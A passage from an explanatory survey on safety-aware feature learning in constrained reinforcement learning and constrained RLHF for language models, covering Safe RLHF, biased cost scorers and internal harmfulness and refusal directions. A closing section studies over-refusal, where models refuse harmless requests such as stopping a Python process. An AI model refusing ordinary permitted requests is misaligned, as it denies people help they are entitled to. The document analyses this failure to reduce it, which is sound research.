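One of the encoder's two objectives concerns dynamics. Another network must predict the features of the next four states from the features of the current state and the next few actions. The dynamics loss is lower when the predicted and actual features point in similar directions. An encoder could minimize this loss by giving every state the same features. To discourage this collapse, the targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, as is common. But an encoder can predict its own features well and still fail to represent a hazard, as the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues showed.

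The other objective therefore concerns safety. From the features, a small network must predict the feasibility score:

F(s, a) = E[max over t of γ^t × c_t]

c_t is 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In a single run, the score is the constraint decay function of Yang and colleagues, which is related to reachability values but works with binary costs. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint.

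In FCSRL, the feasibility score affects only the encoder. The constraint still limits expected total cost, which an ordinary cost critic estimates, and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier still sets the penalty. This makes FCSRL a better test of whether the features help than methods like CCPO, which put a new danger signal directly into the policy update.

### Why the score is easier to learn

Suppose a robot is 10 steps from a hazard and will spend 25 steps inside it. With γ = 0.9, the feasibility score rises from 0.35 to 1 as the robot approaches, stays at 1 inside the hazard, and drops to 0 afterwards. The discounted future cost rises from 3.2 to 9.3 and then falls to 0. The rise and fall add up to 1.65 for the score and about 15.3 for the future cost.

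Cen and colleagues prove that, along any single trajectory, the feasibility score changes no more per step on average than the future cost does. But the proof compares absolute changes, so part of the advantage comes only from the difference in scale. In this example, dividing the future cost by 9.3 reduces its total change to 1.65, the same as the feasibility score's.

Their measurements are more convincing. They plotted rescaled estimates of both quantities across part of a navigation task. The feasibility score had clear peaks at the four obstacles, while the future cost was much noisier. They also compared FCSRL with an otherwise identical method that trained its encoder to predict future cost. A linear model predicted future cost about equally badly from either set of features, with squared errors of 17.6 for FCSRL and 17.3 for the alternative, so training an encoder to predict future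 cost had apparently taught it little about future cost. The linear model predicted the feasibility score better from FCSRL's features, with an error of 0.139 compared with 0.217 for the alternative.

An encoder can also learn about safety directly from the cost critic. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses one encoder for both the reward and cost critics of an agent that controls a power grid, with an adjustable weight on errors in predicted cost. However, Cen and colleagues found that training the encoder through the critics' losses could reduce final performance, so they trained the encoder separately from the critics.

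### More reward at the same cost

To find out which parts of FCSRL mattered, Cen and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used TD3-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and set a cost limit of 10:

| Version | Reward: PointGoal2 | Reward: PointButton1 | Cost: PointGoal2 | Cost: PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 7.8 | 9.8 ± 6.0 |
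| Without the dynamics loss | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 8.5 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Without the feasibility loss | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 10.2 ± 5.8 |
| Learned features without the raw state | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 6.3 |

On PointGoal2, a goal task with many obstacles, removing the feasibility loss cut the reward from 12.7 to 7.1. The average cost stayed close to 10 in every version because the multiplier was already keeping it there, so better features only raised the reward. On the button task, the difference in reward was smaller than the spread between runs.

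The two-state example predicts this result, since the agent that could recognise the dangerous state earned more reward at the same cost. For any budget d up to 0.1, the gap in reward is 0.9 − 9d. The gap shrinks as the budget grows and disappears at 0.1, where both agents may go fast everywhere.

Cen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the limit from 5 to 40 on two other tasks. FCSRL's lead over the strongest alternatives was negligible when the limit was above 30 and grew as the limit became stricter. If FCSRL had only made learning faster, it should have helped under loose limits too. This is some of the best evidence that safety-trained features help specifically with meeting the constraint.

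The multiplier did not always hold the cost at the limit. TD3-Lagrangian violated the constraint when it used only the raw state. With camera images, an agent whose encoder learned only to predict its own future features exceeded the limit on two of the three tasks. An agent whose encoder learned only to recognise altered copies of the same image acted so cautiously on one task that its reward and cost were both close to zero. Poor features can therefore still lead to constraint violations when the cost critic or the multiplier cannot compensate for them.

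Replacing the raw state with safety features can reduce reward. In the last row of the table, agents that received only FCSRL's features earned about half as much reward on PointGoal2 as agents that also received the raw state. The encoder probably discarded details that mattered for reward, such as the distance to the goal.

### Pushing safe and unsafe states apart

A more direct approach is to label states as safe or unsafe and train the encoder to separate them. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use a contrastive loss for each pair of observations:

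- ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖² if both are safe or both unsafe
- max(0, α − ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖²) if one is safe and the other unsafe

The loss pulls states with the same label together and pushes states with different labels apart until their squared distance reaches α, which is 10 in the experiments. Another loss makes the encoder keep enough detail to reconstruct the image.

The agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, and unsafe states include any from which one action leads into lava. The baseline is a safety filter that uses knowledge from related tasks to replace any action whose predicted value is below average. Almost every state has such an action, so the filter interferes even when no lava is nearby. The agent with this filter stayed near the starting point and never reached the goal.

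Doan and colleagues applied the filter only in states whose features were close to those of known unsafe states. The agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal, with far fewer violations than an agent without a filter, though more than the baseline that hardly moved. Better separation again allowed the agent to do more of the task. The evidence is limited to three small grids with three training runs each. The features only decided when to apply the filter; the policy didn't use them, and the experiments included no constrained update.

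These features could make the policy worse if it did depend on them. The contrastive loss pulls the features of all unsafe states together, including those of a state with lava on the left and a state with lava on the right. An agent needs to act differently in those two states, so features that detect danger well can still be poor inputs for a policy.

### Correcting unsafe actions

Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, use learned features to correct a policy's unsafe actions. They collected 100,000 state-action pairs from a robot acting at random, about half of them unsafe. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into features and then reconstructs it, learned to place safe pairs inside a ball in feature space and unsafe pairs outside. When the policy chooses an action whose features fall outside the ball, the method moves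 them to the ball and decodes them into a new action.

They attached this correction to ordinary PPO and ran 50 evaluations with different random seeds:

| Method | PointGoal2: reward / cost | PointPush2: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.26 / 167.46 | 0.41 / 59.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.24 / 54.10 | 0.60 / 31.34 |
| PPO with the autoencoder | −1.12 / 24.32 | −0.07 / 7.70 |

The autoencoder more than halved PPO-Lagrangian's cost, but the agent no longer earned any reward on average. The opposite happened with FCSRL. One likely reason is that PPO has no multiplier to relax the penalty when the cost falls below a budget, so the agent can't trade the extra safety for reward. A robot that does almost nothing would get similar scores, so it is hard to attribute the low cost to good features.

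The labels also cover only immediate violations. If a car is 24 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, coasting would count as safe because the crash is more than a second away. Chzhen and Donti acknowledge that the method has no hard guarantees, needs representative examples of safe and unsafe actions, and can be unstable to train.

In a separate test, they showed that the arrangement of the features matters. On a simple optimisation problem with two disconnected feasible regions, the method found a feasible answer 96.8% of the time. With the same data but without the loss that places safe points inside the ball and unsafe ones outside, the rate fell to 28.4%.

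### Finding the nearest safe example

Sometimes there are no cost labels, only examples of safe behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which learns from 40 human demonstrations per task. When the agent reaches a state unlike those in the demonstrations, SafeQIL finds the closest demonstrated state and uses that state's value to limit its value estimate for the new state.

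On the point robot's goal task, SafeQIL incurred a lower cost than an unconstrained agent (34.2 versus 49.2) but also earned less reward (5.3 versus 27.5). The human demonstrators earned a reward of 11.4 with zero cost.

SafeQIL judges which states are closest by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their size. This can fail badly even for the braking car. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, but at 45 metres and 30 metres per second, it needs about 56 and will crash. The two states have perfect cosine similarity because one is an exact multiple of the other. Real observations contain many more numbers, but cosine similarity still doesn't account for which differences matter for safety.

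Papadopoulos and Vouros list this simple lookup among their method's limitations and propose learning features suited to the task. They also found that performance generally got worse as they increased the number of demonstrations to two, four and eight times the original. They suspect that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so that nearly identical states came with conflicting actions and values. They describe this as state aliasing and suggest giving the network a memory of earlier steps. They haven't yet tested either remedy.

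### Better features or just more supervision?

These results may not mean that features were the problem. SRPL adds labels, stored data and another network. The autoencoder needs 100,000 labelled examples, and SafeQIL needs human demonstrations. This extra information might help any algorithm, regardless of its effect on the features.

The sceptic is partly right about SRPL. On the lidar and joint-sensor tasks, the policy already receives everything the steps-to-cost model receives, so the added numbers can at most make existing information about the state easier to use. Part of the gain also came from the older data, since the version trained only on the current policy's experience did worse.

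However, more supervision alone doesn't explain the ablation, because the plain failure probability also required an extra prediction and gave no benefit. The type of information about danger mattered, as well as the amount of data. The frozen model is further evidence, because the new agent received no additional labels from its own task. The labels used to train the frozen model came from a different task and affected the agent only through its features.

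FCSRL provides stronger evidence. It earned more reward on most tasks than the alternative that predicted future cost, especially where the constraint was hard to satisfy. Both used the same network sizes, kind of loss and cost labels, so the choice of target can explain the difference, but the amount of supervision can't. The feasibility score is a better signal, as supporters of the cost-signal view may argue, but it improved the agent only by changing the features, because the multiplier and the cost critic still used ordinary costs.

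It is also unclear whether features can improve safety without safety labels. Zhou and colleagues trained their features only to predict transitions, but their agents learned too little of the tasks for the results to settle the question.

None of these experiments measured whether the original policy's features had merged dangerous and harmless states. A direct test could use pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of a hazard, as Mootz and colleagues did for safety filters. It would check whether SRPL or FCSRL helps most on the pairs that the original encoder fails to separate. If the gains were just as large on pairs that it already separated, they would have to come from something other than removing this aliasing.

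## Do the same limits appear when language models are trained under safety constraints?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further to give answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People may prefer a harmful answer because it is thorough, so some researchers add a constraint on harm, using methods developed for robots.

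### From robots to answers

The policy is now the language model. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Most RLHF work uses a simpler version, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends. For a prompt x and an answer y, the problem becomes:

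maximise E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

R is a reward model that scores helpfulness, and C is a cost model that scores harm. Both are usually neural networks trained on human judgements. π_ref is the language model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. CPO's trust region moves with the policy after every update, but π_ref stays fixed, so this KL penalty restrains the total change over training.

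### Safe RLHF step by step

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Its starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53% of the evaluation prompts.

The model wrote three to six answers to each training prompt. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a thorough answer to a question about committing a crime could be ranked as more helpful but also more harmful. Separating the two rankings raised agreement among the crowdworkers from 62% for a single overall ranking to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

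The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, the loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

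Dai and colleagues then trained the language model using PPO, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. They wanted every answer to have a cost below zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they constrained the average instead. This constraint is weaker than a limit on a robot's collisions because the costs can be negative. For example, nine very safe answers with a cost of −2 each and one very harmful answer with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

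The researchers repeated the whole process three times. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that the model still handled badly and added them to the training set. By the end, human raters judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful and found it more helpful than the original model. Each round brought new prompts, labels, and reward and cost models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

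A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier.

### Errors in the cost model

On test data, the cost model from the third round matched the crowdworkers' harmlessness rankings 74% of the time and their safety labels 86% of the time. The policy learns from the cost model's scores, including those that are wrong.

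*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a refusal that calls doing this "dangerous and unethical". The cost model scored the refusal as unsafe, at 0.70.

They also blame the loss function, but the examples of keyword errors are stronger evidence. They argue that the rankings can outweigh the safety labels and push a safe answer's score above zero, because five answers to one prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels. However, they count each label only once. In the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it, each pair includes both answers' labels, so the label terms grow as fast as the ranking terms.

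Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that learned only from safe and unsafe labels. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on average cost above the budget. A kinked penalty like this can be exact at a finite weight. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost made their training much less effective at reducing harm. The two groups used different data, so the quality of the labels may matter more than the choice of loss.

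Even an accurate model of human judgement can become unreliable as the policy changes. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One automatic score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human's reply, and another measured whether the two had the same intent. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgement. As training raised either score, this average first rose and then fell.

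They used these turning points as constraints. Their best method required both scores to reach their turning points and stay there, while keeping the trained model as close as possible to the original. Its multipliers could become negative, which pushed a score back down if it went too high. This method outperformed PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse.

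None of these scores measured harm, but a cost model could fail in the same way, so that low scores no longer indicate safe answers. A budget offers some protection because a Lagrangian method stops pushing the cost down once the policy is comfortably within budget, whereas a fixed penalty on cost keeps pushing it down.

### A safety test before release

Chittepu and colleagues added a margin to Safe RLHF's constraint. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. The algorithm then runs a statistical test on unused prompts and returns no model if the test fails.

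Researchers used the new method to train three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared one model's answers to 100 prompts with those of a version trained with Safe RLHF. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's answer in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, and rated the rest as ties. In 30 trials with the smallest model, the method never released an unsafe model. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of 9%.

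"Unsafe" here means that the average score from the cost model exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore applies only to the cost model's scores, and only for prompts like those in the test. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, the safety test will also count that answer as low-cost.

### A budget read through a biased scorer

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how much a biased cost can matter. The policy was a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and text. One 10% budget limited harmful answers, and another limited refusals of harmless requests. A separate open model estimated the probability of each.

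The scorer ranked answers well but overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so its estimate could not fall to 10% even if the policy never refused. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The resulting pressure against refusing made the harm budget much less effective.

Han corrected the scorer's estimates using a few hundred labelled answers and applied the correction only to the penalty and the multiplier update. These are averages over three training runs:

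| Training | Harmful answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction barely changed how the scorer ranked answers, and the policy started from the same network each time. The difference between the last two rows therefore can't be due to information missing from the policy's features.

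In another test, Han kept a second scorer's ranking intact but cubed the probabilities used for the constraint, so that 0.5 became 0.125. The constraint then appeared to be satisfied, the harm multiplier fell to zero, and harm was no lower than without a budget.

The update rule caused a separate failure. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to each prompt, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by their standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, raising the multiplier from 0 to 3 makes both the differences and their standard deviation four times as large, so the larger penalty has no additional effect. With this version of GRPO and the corrected scorer, the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than without a budget. The 4.8% result required a version that standardises reward and cost separately before weighting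 them.

How well a fixed penalty worked also depended on the scorer. A weight of 2 did about as well as the budget with one scorer but clearly worse than the corrected budget with the other. Han's experiments therefore support parts of the update-rule, penalty and cost-signal views, but they don't rule out that better features would have helped.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A language model's features can contain information about harm that the model doesn't use to choose an answer. The cost model is usually a separate network from the policy, so either may have information that the other lacks.

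Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's features at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, including the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. The features grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful at the earlier point, and by whether the model would refuse them at the later one. At the earlier point, the features of harmful requests that the model answered still tended to resemble those of other harmful requests, so the model often had the relevant information and answered anyway.

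To test cause and effect, the researchers computed the average difference between the features of harmful and harmless requests, which they call the harmfulness direction. Adding it to the features of a harmless request made the model refuse. When asked whether the request could cause harm, the model also answered "Certainly" instead of "No". Adding a refusal direction also caused refusals, but the model generally still answered "No".

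The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but the unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. In a discussion of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that the refusal direction mainly makes refusal words more likely. "No" is close to a refusal word, so the direction could produce it whatever the model's judgement. The grouping of requests at the two points doesn't have this problem.

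Reading harm from a model's features can also be misleading. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace, examined 39 versions of the language model Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. A simple test based on the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. But when another model reworded the test prompts, the scores for early versions fell from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.5 is chance), apparently because the test had relied on individual words. Later versions scored well even on the reworded prompts.

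The cost model can sometimes detect harm with less information than the policy has. Han's scorer received only text, although some requests made sense only with their images. It could still detect many harmful answers because the answers revealed the subject. In one run without a budget, 32 of the 59 harmful answers to such requests named the activity in their first few sentences.

### What further training changes

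If further training mostly changes how a model uses its existing features, the features it starts with should affect how safe it becomes. The evidence suggests that they do, though little of it comes from training under safety constraints.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) trained four families of models to refuse harmful requests, using several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After training, the researchers added the refusal direction they had measured beforehand. This had the same effect as before with every method except one that amplified the direction during training. Most methods therefore seem to have preserved the model's existing representation of refusal.

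Reinforcement learning on other tasks may also leave safety largely intact. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning had almost no effect. The comparison measured only the models' answers, so their internal features could have changed without affecting behaviour.

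Earlier training also affects how well refusals survive later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared copies of a model trained on a final 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety-related text, followed by identical fine-tuning and DPO. The copy trained on safety-related text lost fewer of its refusals during DPO. In one model family, this happened even though that copy had refused slightly less often before DPO, so a model's refusal rate doesn't fully predict how well its refusals will survive more training.

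*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) taught models to check whether their own answers were safe. After the same reinforcement learning, these models were safer than models that had started with ordinary safety fine-tuning. The result resembles SRPL's gains from teaching a robot to predict danger. The same objection applies, because the training gave the models new information as well as different features.

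### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal happens when a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

Aliasing would explain this well, since a model that couldn't tell the two requests apart would refuse both if harm were heavily penalized. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports some evidence for this. A classifier trained on a model's features to separate ordinary harmless requests from malicious ones classified most of the harmless requests that the model had refused as malicious.

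Zhao and colleagues found instead that, at the last token of the request, the features of refused harmless requests were closer to those of other harmless requests. They resembled the features of refused requests only after the formatting. Both findings could be right if the classifier used features that already reflected the decision to refuse. In that case, the model would have represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

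A faulty cost model can cause the same behaviour. Suppose a helpful answer to the Python question has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 0. The answer is harmless, but the cost model gives it a cost of 0.8 because it contains the word "kill", while the refusal has a cost of 0. With a multiplier of 2, the answer scores 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so the language model gives it. With a multiplier of 5, the answer scores −1, so the language model refuses, however well its features represent the request. Other prompts may have raised the multiplier, since one multiplier usually applies to all prompts.

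The labels can also be at fault. Pandit and colleagues instructed their classifier to label any answer with potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. A policy trained on such labels may learn to refuse legitimate questions.

The mix of training examples also affects over-refusal. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) found that adding more safety examples made models safer but eventually made them refuse more harmless requests. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as ordinary ways of asking for help. The less a reworded harmless request resembled the training examples, the less often models refused it. Models also tended to refuse harmless requests whose features resembled those of the phrases they had learned to refuse, so features may contribute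 to over-refusal even when the training data is the original cause.

A larger network can reduce over-refusal without new data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes increasing a model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same safety data and training method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the larger model refused harmful requests slightly less reliably. Better features could explain most of the improvement, but given that decline, some of it may only reflect a greater willingness to answer.

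Han's results suggest that over-refusal may not reflect a fixed limit in the features. When Han instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 5.0% of harmful prompts but refused 25% of harmless ones. Training with the corrected budget achieved a similar harm rate and reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 4%. Either the original features already separated most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones, or brief training made them do so.

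### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A language model begins safety training with features learned from a vast amount of text, whereas a robot's encoder usually learns only from the robot's own experience. The language model's features probably already distinguish most of the requests that matter, so complete aliasing should be less common. The capacity of the network still matters in theory. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries, proves a duality result much like that of Paternain and colleagues, in which the duality gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate the required policies.

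Safety training for language models can also be very short. Han's runs had 80 updates of 32 answers each, or 2,560 answers in total. The PPO agents whose features collapsed had trained for many millions of steps, so successful short runs are weak evidence that longer training would avoid collapse.

The cost model can score a single answer as soon as it is complete, so the algorithm doesn't need a critic to predict costs many steps ahead. This advantage shrinks in longer interactions. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a process with no fixed end, because people may continue talking to a model indefinitely. Reflection's safety training includes multi-turn conversations and tasks in which the model uses tools. An early action in such a task could make harm likely much later, which brings back the problem of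 delayed costs.

Harm during training also differs between robots and language models. A robot that crashes while learning has already done damage, whereas a language model's harmful practice answer may reach only a scoring program or a paid annotator. But a model that learns from real users can harm them during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to meet the harm constraints, including the slightly altered policies used to collect feedback.

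The largest difference is in how the cost is calculated. Safety Gym calculates it from the simulated robot's position and contacts, so a collision always adds to it. A language model's cost usually comes from another network, which may represent a harmful answer and a harmless one the same way. Both answers would then receive the same cost, and the constraint would not train the policy to avoid the harmful one, even if the policy represented the difference perfectly.
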